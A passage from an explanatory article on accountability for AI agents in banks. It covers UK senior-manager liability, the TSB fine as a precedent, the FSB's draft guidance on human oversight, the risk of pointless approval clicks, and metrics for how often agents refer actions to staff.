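3. She did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect from someone in her position to prevent it.

She is therefore not automatically liable for every payment an agent gets wrong. A single $8,000 payment to a fraudster may not break any regulatory requirement. But suppose agents send 300 payments from customers' accounts to criminals over six months because the bank set only a value threshold. If that breaches the rules on systems and controls, the regulators will want to know who chose the threshold, whether anyone had warned her about changed bank details, and how many minutes her reviewers had for each case.

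The regime has no senior role solely for AI. The FCA said in 2024 that technology generally falls to a bank's head of operations, while the chief risk officer answers for overall risk controls. An agent that handles lending could also concern the head of the lending business. Unless the bank writes down who is responsible for the agent's combined powers, each of these three executives could assume that one of the others is responsible, which is the gap Certavixx described.

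The closest precedent is an ordinary computer failure at TSB, a UK bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI company's word that its agent will always ask for approval takes a similar risk. The FSB's draft suggests that firms check, before buying a system, whether its design allows people to oversee it and what human oversight the supplier provides when it updates the model.

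Personal responsibility could also encourage pointless approvals. A nervous manager might require someone to click "approve" on all 2,050 supplier payments so that each has a name on it. On the figures above, she would spend $4,000 a month to prevent $360 of losses on the ordinary payments, and her reviewers would have less attention for the 40 payments that matter most. The clicks would also shift some of the blame to the reviewers. She would have better evidence that she took reasonable steps if she recorded why she chose each trigger, how many planted frauds her staff caught, and what she changed when they missed some.

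Most public figures on agents in finance measure how many firms use them. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active use of agents, including 29% who were only running pilots. PYMNTS reports that 95% of large financial firms have widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes, but those tools need not be agents. Neither figure measures how often agents ask for approval or how often people refuse it.

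A bank that followed the FSB's draft would already be tracking overrides, so it could publish the share of actions its agents refer to staff and the share of those that staff change. If staff change a quarter of the referred actions, the referrals are probably useful. If an agent refers 40% of its actions and staff change almost none, either the triggers for referral are too broad or staff have stopped checking.
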